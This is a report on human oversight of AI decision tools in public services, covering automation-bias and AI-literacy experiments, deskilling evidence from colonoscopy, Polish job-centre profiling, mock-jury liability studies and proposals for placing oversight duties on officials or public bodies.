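*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI knowledge and automation bias, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which they thought came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

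Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's AI background using a short quiz, their experience of programming and AI applications, and how much they had heard about AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, who think they understand AI but do not yet recognise its limits.

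If that is right, a short introductory course could make officials more prone to automation bias. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The better evidence comes from people who did badly in the practice rounds. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer, the share of switches that went from wrong to right rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

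The experiment does not show that AI knowledge caused any of this, because the researchers measured people's background and did not assign it. People who know about AI may differ in other ways that affect how they use advice. The quiz also counted for only a fifth of the score, and only 25 people answered both of its questions correctly. The score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of knowing a particular tool's error rates.

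Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, in the easier rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public).

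The cadets' greater knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers adjusted for AI background, accuracy in the practice rounds and other factors, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, while AI background itself made no significant difference. Military training or the selection of cadets may have mattered more. The cadets did respond to evidence about the tool, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. This information hardly affected the public.

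### Teaching people about AI

Randomised trials give better evidence of the teaching's effects. In Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), 36 Estonian school pupils read either a basic introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. They then saw its answers to eight maths puzzles, four of which were wrong.

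Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, against 55.9% for those who had read the basic text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 36.8% of its right answers, against 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Out of eight decisions about whether to trust ChatGPT, the average pupil made about 3.4 mistakes after the longer text and 3.0 after the basic one. Pupils who read the longer text still felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely.

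The trial had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and four minutes of reading is little training. Other short texts have had different effects. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated to it 14.1 percentage points more often. This was probably sensible, since the AI generally improved their performance.

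Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots fail, then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer and asking again. Two days later they used a chatbot to solve science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, but some of these questions left out important information.

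The 76 pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of these poor questions, compared with 66.7% among the 40 who had not. After accepting one, those who had attended asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond a few days. Still, this is the most encouraging of these studies. A benefits authority could copy the method by having officials practise on old cases with known outcomes.

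A much longer course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which were unaltered for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

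Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the flawed cases by an average of about 28 points.

The trial randomised the errors, not the training, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the help that good advice gave the other doctors. But the trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

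### Error rates, warnings and explanations

Officials might do better with information about the tool when they decide. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. ChatGPT's recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

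Because the doctors saw both kinds of information together, it is unclear which one helped. The case-by-case rating came from three other AI models, so it was in effect a second opinion. A benefits office could easily tell its officials that one flag in four is right, but this trial does not show that the overall figure would be enough. Warning them about particular cases would be harder, because the office would need a way to tell which flags were doubtful.

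General warnings seem to do little good. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* summarises experiments by Peters and Scharlau, in which people classified images with advice from an AI that the researchers deliberately made worse over time. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. A more specific warning worked better in an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021), cited by Puppart and Aru, where a short text explaining that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Unlike a general warning to be careful with AI, a warning that flags on claimants over 55 are less often right gives an official a reason to doubt some flags more than others.

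Explanations can make oversight worse. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people were more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when it gave written reasons, while highlighting parts of the text made no noticeable difference. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that AI experience changed which explanations misled people. When the AI wrongly disagreed with their first choice, people without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time if they saw a written explanation. People with experience were misled most by bar charts, which led them to switch 59.0% of the time. They were also slightly less likely to accept a correction when the AI was right (47.1% against 51.0%).

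The effect of an explanation may depend on whether the reader can check the reasons it gives. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw written explanations were best at both following the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones on questions from an American law school admission test. On visual puzzles, people who saw such explanations rejected the fewest wrong answers, although the differences were not statistically significant. An admission test question contains the text needed to check an argument. But if a fraud tool lists "recent change of address" as a reason, the official can use the file to check that the claimant moved, but not how much the move should count.

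### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether overseers meet the standard in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

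A checklist is easy to use but may not measure how well an official oversees AI. The official in the 200-case example could pass every item and still do worse than the tool. Langer and colleagues add that nobody can write a complete list, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the organisation justifies it afterwards.

Experiments measure performance directly but take far more work. If each case takes ten minutes, testing one official on 200 cases takes about 33 hours. Testing 50 officials would take roughly one employee's working year, not counting the time needed to establish the right answers. Langer and colleagues also note that organisations need staff who can design such studies, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a system update or a change of personnel. Results from one setting may not apply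 in another. Fairness is especially hard to test because it has several definitions, and no decision can satisfy all of them.

Even 200 cases may not be enough to tell whether a particular official is competent. The official in the example made 24 good overrides and 32 bad ones. If each override had been equally likely to be good or bad, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one test in three. A less time-consuming design would give 50 officials 20 cases each, which would take about 170 hours and produce 1,000 decisions. That would show fairly well whether the team improves on the tool, but very little about any one member.

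Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. But a clear pass on the checklist is weak evidence of performance, so an office that experimented only in doubtful cases would miss officials like the one in the example. Running at least a small experiment for every high-risk tool would be safer. Officials may also be more alert in a test than at work, especially if half the test's predictions are wrong, as in the trials with doctors. Hiding some cases with known answers in the ordinary workload would help.

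### What an overseer needs besides knowledge

An official can do well in a test and still fail at work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory by Sterz and colleagues (2024), who argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The overseer must have the means to intervene (causal power); enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it (epistemic access); self-control, which somebody who is exhausted or drunk may lack; and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

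A course mainly improves epistemic access, but only partly, because the official also needs the claimant's documents and the tool's track record. The first two conditions resemble Silva Urdaneta's tests for legal fault, described earlier. The other two concern fatigue and motive, which an employer can influence through workloads, breaks and how it treats staff who disagree with the tool.

Faas and colleagues ran workshops that show how time limits hinder oversight. They gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as using the AI's known strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points. AI competence may therefore help overseers decide what to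 check when time is limited, but the workshops explored how people experienced the task and do not show which approach catches the most errors.

Motives are harder to train. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, piloted structured discussions with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students. Participants considered an AI application, wrote down the risk they thought most serious, and listened to each other's recommendations. This might make officials take their role more seriously, but the pilots did not test whether anybody became better at catching errors. Such exercises also would not remove the temptation to follow a score to avoid blame.

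Giving an official more power does not always improve decisions. Suppose the official in the 200-case example needed a manager's approval for each override, and the manager refused half of them at random. Errors would fall from 48 to 44, because this official's overrides introduce more errors than they correct. The same rule would raise errors from 24 to 32 for the more skilled official in the table.

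*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It distinguishes between detecting the AI's errors and "synergy", in which the person also trusts the AI when it works well, so that the two together outperform either alone. The official in the example detects most of the tool's errors but does not achieve synergy. A public body needs to decide which of these it expects, because an official who aims only to detect errors has little reason to worry about overriding correct predictions.

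### What a training certificate can show a court

A certificate can show that an official attended a course, when they attended and, if the syllabus is attached, what the course covered. This may help a public body prove that it met a legal duty to train staff, or answer a claim that it put untrained people in charge of a tool. The same record can also count against the official. Someone whose course taught that three in four flags are false will find it hard to argue that they acted in good faith when they treated a flag as proof of fraud.

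A training certificate is weak evidence that an official was competent. The doctors in the 2025 trial had all completed 20 hours of training, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. Officials' own statements that they understand AI would add little. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

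Having or lacking a certificate also does not show how thoroughly an official investigated the claimant's case. Even a trained official may have refused the claim without opening the file. A court would learn more from the official's notes.

A test result would be better evidence of competence than a certificate if the result recorded the tool's version, the share of wrong predictions the official overrode and the share of right predictions the official overrode. But testing carries a legal risk for the public body. If the test showed that officials made more errors than the tool alone, and the body changed nothing, a claimant could use the result to argue that the body knew its human check did not work. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer certificates to tests, unless a regulator required tests or courts treated failure to test as evidence of carelessness.

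## What happens to competence as reliance on AI grows?

A test shows how well an official oversees an AI tool on the day of the test. Over the following years, the official may lose the skill by leaving the work to the tool, or keep the skill but stop using it for fear of blame. The tool may also become so accurate that a court asks why the official did not follow it. Each of these changes affects the duty of competence, the legal or professional duty to have the knowledge and skill their task requires.

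### Do people lose skills they leave to a machine?

Losing a skill in this way is called deskilling. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people maintain the judgement needed for oversight through practice, and that AI is taking over this practice. On that view, improving a tool could make people worse at overseeing it. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the best-known study is about colonoscopy.

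Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the equipment switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

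In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the fall, it did so even though the doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the AI. Detection had been at least as good before the AI was introduced, but someone who compared only the later days with and without it would conclude that it improved detection by about three points. A benefits authority could make the same mistake if it didn't measure its officials' unaided work before they started using a tool.

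The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Patients in the later period were younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for sex and age group hardly changed the result. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling and calls this one an early signal.

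A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI helped the seven less experienced doctors without teaching them much. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it and was 36.3% afterwards, but the apparent gain over the first phase almost vanished when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which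 raised the group's average.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. A temporary decline would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the Polish doctors became less focused, citing a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. But the Norwegian trial did not test the doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI, so it cannot show whether their performance dipped and then recovered.

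An official who sees scores every day is more like the Polish doctors. But neither study measured the skill an overseer needs most, noticing when the AI is wrong while using it. Both also studied people who had learned the job without AI. An official who joins after the tool arrives may never acquire the skill.

### The job centres that almost never said no

Evidence from public offices mostly covers how often staff override a tool, not how well they could work without it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. It awarded fixed points for 24 pieces of information and did not learn from past cases, so it was not AI in the sense used here. But staff could accept or change its result, which is the same task an official has with an AI prediction.

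According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that staff changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. A higher count still put the share below 4%. The profile mattered because about 30% of people were assigned the third one, for which job centres offered little help.

Staff rarely overrode the system, even though 44% of the job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to give reasons for changing a profile, but not for accepting one.

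Staff also cannot correct more errors than the number of decisions they override. If the Polish system had put 10% of people in the wrong profile, staff who changed only 1% of profiles could have corrected at most a tenth of those errors.

Recorded overrides can, however, understate how often staff use their own judgement. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who were critical of the system also worked around it without openly correcting it. Some adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted. This may have helped the unemployed person, but the file would then show the official agreeing with the computer and omit the real reason for the decision.

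Deskilling does not explain this behaviour well, because many of the staff evidently had their own opinions about the right profile. The bail judges described earlier, who worked under different pressures, overrode 54% of recommendations to detain. How often officials override a tool seems to depend heavily on the consequences they expect to face for doing so.

### Why a cautious official may follow the worse advice

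The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the same fear. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may decide not to override a system because they worry about the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. This is defensive reliance, in which officials follow the tool to protect themselves, whether or not they believe it.

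Suppose a tool recommends a training course for each jobseeker, and in 1,000 cases an experienced official would choose a different course. The tool's choice would be a mistake in 20% of these cases and the official's in 15%. Managers would blame the official for 10% of the mistakes made by following the tool, but for 40% of the mistakes made by overriding it.

| | Mistakes in 1,000 cases | Share of mistakes that bring blame | Cases that bring blame |
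|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool | 200 | 10% | 20 (2%) |
| Override the tool | 150 | 40% | 60 (6%) |

Overriding the tool would spare 50 people an unsuitable course, but it would triple the official's risk of blame. An official who wanted to avoid blame would therefore follow the less accurate advice. Better training would not easily change this. If it reduced the official's mistakes from 15% to 10%, overriding would still bring blame in 4% of cases. Overriding would become as safe for the official as following only if the official's mistakes fell to 5%, a quarter of the tool's rate.

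The calculation is slightly different for a fraud flag because the claim is either fraudulent or honest, so either following the flag or overriding it must be right. With the same blame rates, overriding is safer for the official only if they are more than 80% sure that the flag is wrong. At 80%, following and overriding carry the same 8% chance of blame (80% × 10% and 20% × 40%, respectively). An official who is 70% sure that a claimant is honest therefore still has a selfish reason to refuse the claim.

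### Do jurors blame people for rejecting AI advice?

The blame rates in this example are invented, but several experiments have tested whether people blame doctors more for rejecting AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician choosing a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or a much higher, non-standard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

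In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. The table shows the average ratings for each dose with and without an AI recommendation for it.

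| Participants | Standard dose, recommended | Standard dose, not recommended | Non-standard dose, recommended | Non-standard dose, not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, an AI recommendation made either dose look 1.22 points more reasonable, while choosing the standard dose added only 0.68 points. Physicians therefore did not protect themselves by rejecting unusual AI advice in favour of ordinary practice.

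The later results are similar but weaker. Among US adults, the benefit of having the AI's support fell to 0.42 points. When the physician gave the non-standard dose, German adults made almost no distinction, while German physicians made one of 0.76 points. The physicians' difference for the standard dose could be due to chance, however, and only 248 of them were in the analysis. Small differences in ratings also cannot show how much more often a physician would lose in court.

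In another experiment, which asked directly about liability, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

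These experiments support the assumption that overriding the tool brings more blame, but not four times as much. If the brain-bleed percentages replaced the invented blame rates, following the tool would bring blame in 10.0% of cases and overriding it in 10.9%. With the cancer percentages, overriding would bring slightly less blame (11.8% against 12.7%), because the official makes fewer mistakes than the tool. An official trying to avoid blame would then have little reason to prefer the worse advice.

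But jurors judge only the cases that reach them. Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance of liability once harm has occurred from the chance that harm occurs. An official's risk of blame also depends on whether anybody complains. After a child dies, an inquiry will easily find the high score that a social worker overrode. If an official refuses an honest claimant because of an AI flag, the claimant may never learn about the flag. The difference in blame between overriding and following the AI could therefore be much larger than the jury experiments suggest.

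Most officials will never face a jury over a prediction, and the public body usually pays any damages. The Polish staff feared their supervisors, and mock-jury experiments don't measure that fear. Following a tool can also feel risky. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, psychiatrists worried about legal risk if they disagreed with a suicide-risk tool, but one also expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the tool would be at fault if the patient died.

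Evidence about the tool's mistakes can reduce blame. In Bernstein's experiment, some participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. Only 48.8% of them held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had found, about the same as when the AI had missed it too. In the fraud example, three quarters of flags are false, so an official who wrongly cleared a flagged claimant would have a stronger argument. The official could use that argument only if somebody had measured the error rate, which gives officials a personal reason to ask for it.

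### Could it be careless not to use AI?

As AI tools improve, officials may also be blamed for not using them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. The test, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism should have used AI in that context. The Taskforce treats AI like any other tool, so applying this test requires no new law.

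Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the statement's three examples of professionals not using or recommending AI. A radiologist does not use a system that is extremely good at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among similar transactions too numerous for people to review individually. A solicitor does not tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents.

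The auditor is the closest comparison to a benefits authority, which may also have far more claims than its staff can investigate. But the auditor uses AI to decide what to examine, so even if an authority had a duty to screen claims with AI, an official would not necessarily have a duty to refuse the claims that the AI flagged. An official also cannot buy a fraud tool, so any duty to adopt one would fall on the authority. English courts might not recognise that duty, because they are reluctant to hold that officials owe benefit claimants a duty of care.

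A more realistic question for the official is whether it is careless to reject a recommendation already on the screen. Berz argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* that a tool's statistical superiority does not by itself create a duty to use or follow it. Clinicians may not know whether the test data resembled their own patients. They also need to know whether the tool is better than they are, which a comparison with the average clinician does not show.

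Suppose a tool is right in 90% of all claims and officials are right in 85%. If a fifth of claims come from self-employed people, the tool could be right in only 70% of those and 95% of the rest. If officials are right 85% of the time in both groups, following the tool would double their error rate on self-employed people's claims, from 15% to 30%. The tool's higher overall accuracy would be a poor reason to call an official careless for overriding it on one of those claims.

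Berz also notes that the law is generally cautious about deciding individual cases from statistics. English courts have sometimes asked whether a defendant's conduct doubled the claimant's risk of injury, but answering that requires complete and sound data. A pattern in the data can also be a coincidence or have some other cause. Berz would therefore normally impose a duty to use or follow a tool only if it met the transparency tests described earlier.

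This is a good objection to a rule that whoever has the better average must prevail, but it weakens as an authority learns more about its own tool. If the authority had tested the tool on its own past claims, group by group, and compared the results with its officials' unaided decisions, it would have resolved much of the uncertainty about performance. It would then be hard to defend an official who overrode the tool on a hunch, even if the tool could not explain each score. A document that the tool never used would still be a good reason to override it.

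Such a duty could also make defensive reliance worse. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that if AI becomes part of the standard of care, physicians may feel pressure to defer to it. Deskilling could also lower the standard for unaided work, because a court that looks to customary practice may stop expecting a skill that nearly everyone in the occupation has lost.

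### What can an overseer add when the tool is usually right?

The official in the 200-case test described earlier overrode 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones. If the tool improved until it was wrong in only 2% of cases, the same official would correct 12 of its 20 errors in 1,000 cases but add 196 new ones. An official who caught those 12 errors would still do more harm than good if they overrode more than about 1.2% of the right recommendations. When the tool was wrong in 20% of cases, that limit was 15%.

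Officials also get less practice at catching errors. If a tool is wrong in about 2% of cases, an official who handles 500 cases a year would see about ten errors, and might never find out about most of them. The EDPS calls it misleading to assume that a person and a machine together always do better than either alone. If the tool is very accurate, an overseer who reconsiders every case from scratch will probably make the decisions worse.

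The overseer can still contribute information the tool lacks, such as a letter that arrived after it produced the score. They can also notice that the tool is predicting the wrong thing, as with the housing tool that forecast officers' findings rather than whether applicants were vulnerable. They may be the first to notice a breakdown. A tool that is normally wrong in 2% of cases might be wrong in 30% after a software fault or a change in the law, and its past error rate would not reflect the change.

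The EDPS warns against assuming that the tool will recognise such cases and refer them to an official, and recommends designing systems to do so. A benefits system could, for example, alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. The official could then focus on the claims where human review is most likely to improve the decision. The alerts would not reveal a fault that also affected them, so somebody still has to know what a normal claim looks like.

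### Does practice without the tool help?

The World Economic Forum article recommends that employers require regular practice without AI, rather than leave it to individuals, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. This seems sensible for officials who must recognise a breakdown or keep working through one, but the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it would be enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. If AI caused the decline, that much ordinary unaided work did not prevent it.

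Practice may work better if officials find out whether their decisions were right, which they often don't in ordinary work. If the tool makes decisions more accurate, practising without it on live claims also exposes claimants to more mistakes. Suppose officials are wrong in 15% of cases alone and 10% with the tool. An office that set aside 5% of its 10,000 claims for unaided practice would make about 25 extra mistakes.

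Practising on old claims with known outcomes avoids this problem. At ten minutes each, 20 claims a month would take an official a little over three hours. The office could show some claims without a recommendation, so that officials maintain their own judgement, and others with a wrong recommendation, so that they practise catching errors. Officials would need both exercises, because they can be good at assessing claims and still defer to a score they disagree with.

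Officials could also write down a provisional view of each live claim before they see the score. This would give them daily practice without withholding the tool from anybody, although the score might still sway their final decision. Reviewing a case twice may also offer some legal protection. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment by Bernstein's team about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, 75% of mock jurors found fault, compared with 53% after two reviews. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts, and that a second review might not help when the AI itself misses the problem.

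Recording a view first takes time, which the Polish job-centre staff did not have. Practice would also do little for officials who already know that a result is wrong but expect trouble if they change it. Moving liability from the official to the public body could remove some of their fear, but not their fear of a supervisor. A job centre could at least ask staff for a one-line reason whether they accept a profile or change it, so that agreeing with the computer also requires an explanation.

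## Should the expertise sit with the official, the public body or the supplier?

A benefits authority could train every official to understand its fraud tool, hire a few specialists to monitor the tool, or rely on the engineers who built it. Most authorities will do some of each, but few can afford to do all three thoroughly. The choice also affects who takes the blame when an honest claimant goes unpaid.

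### The official who signs

On one view, whoever signs a decision must understand what went into it, because otherwise nobody is really accountable to the citizen. The official is usually the only person who reads the claimant's file before the authority decides. Engineers can improve the tool later, and analysts can report that three flags in four are wrong, but neither can stop an individual mistaken refusal before it is issued. The claimant can also ask the official for reasons. If the official cannot say what part the flag played, the claimant may get only an assurance that the system works well on average, which is little help to someone whose case it got wrong.

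This is convincing as far as the meaning of the flag goes, but less so if it makes the official answerable for the tool's design, the threshold and the caseload, which other people chose. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

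Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. A pipe that clogged that night had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes made the accident worse, but points out that managers, designers and regulators had created the conditions for those mistakes.

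Some failures do not produce a moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame for a system's fault. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technician had almost no way of seeing the fault, and that the public heard about it only after months of inquiries. By the same reasoning, a social worker who relied on a low risk score shortly before a child's death is more likely to be blamed than a benefits officer whose wrongful refusals are discovered over several years.

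Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. The public body usually pays any damages, so an official is more likely to face discipline or suffer a damaged reputation than to pay. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives an example from Detroit, where a false facial recognition match led police to arrest the wrong man. The police chief, who had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline.

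More training could increase the official's risk of being held liable. An official with a certificate in AI oversight will look more in control than one without, even if both have 90 seconds for each case and neither can change the threshold.

### The public body that chose the tool

Green would put the main burden on the agency. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most of the research he reviewed contradicts. They also make doubtful tools look safe, so agency leaders and suppliers can take credit for a tool's successes and blame its operators for its failures. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

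The first criticism now looks a little too sweeping, because child-protection teams in Colorado used a score well in a randomised trial. But that trial is close to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce under his two-stage proposal.

In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency would write a report justifying the tool. It would have to consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision requires, and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the tool. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the tool improves their decisions. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because they are quicker and cheaper to test, and then the staff who would use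 the tool. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor oversight after the launch, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green's model at the local level is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and then accepts or rejects the proposal.

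A fraud tool that is wrong three times in four should fail the first stage if officials would use it as a ground for refusing benefits, but it might pass if they would use it as a reason to check documents. The authority would have to show that officials who receive the flags catch more fraud than officials who check claims at random, without refusing more honest people. It would need staff who can design a trial to test this, so Green's approach requires the public body to have technical expertise whether or not the official has any. If a claimant later suffers harm, people can ask why the authority adopted the tool as well as whether the official checked it.

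This takes time and money, and it delays the benefits of a useful tool. DWP, for instance, would have lost some of the £4.4 million its model has saved. A more serious objection is that the authority would be assessing itself. An authority under pressure to cut fraud has a reason to choose favourable tests, and voters may care more about fraud than about the honest people the tool flags.

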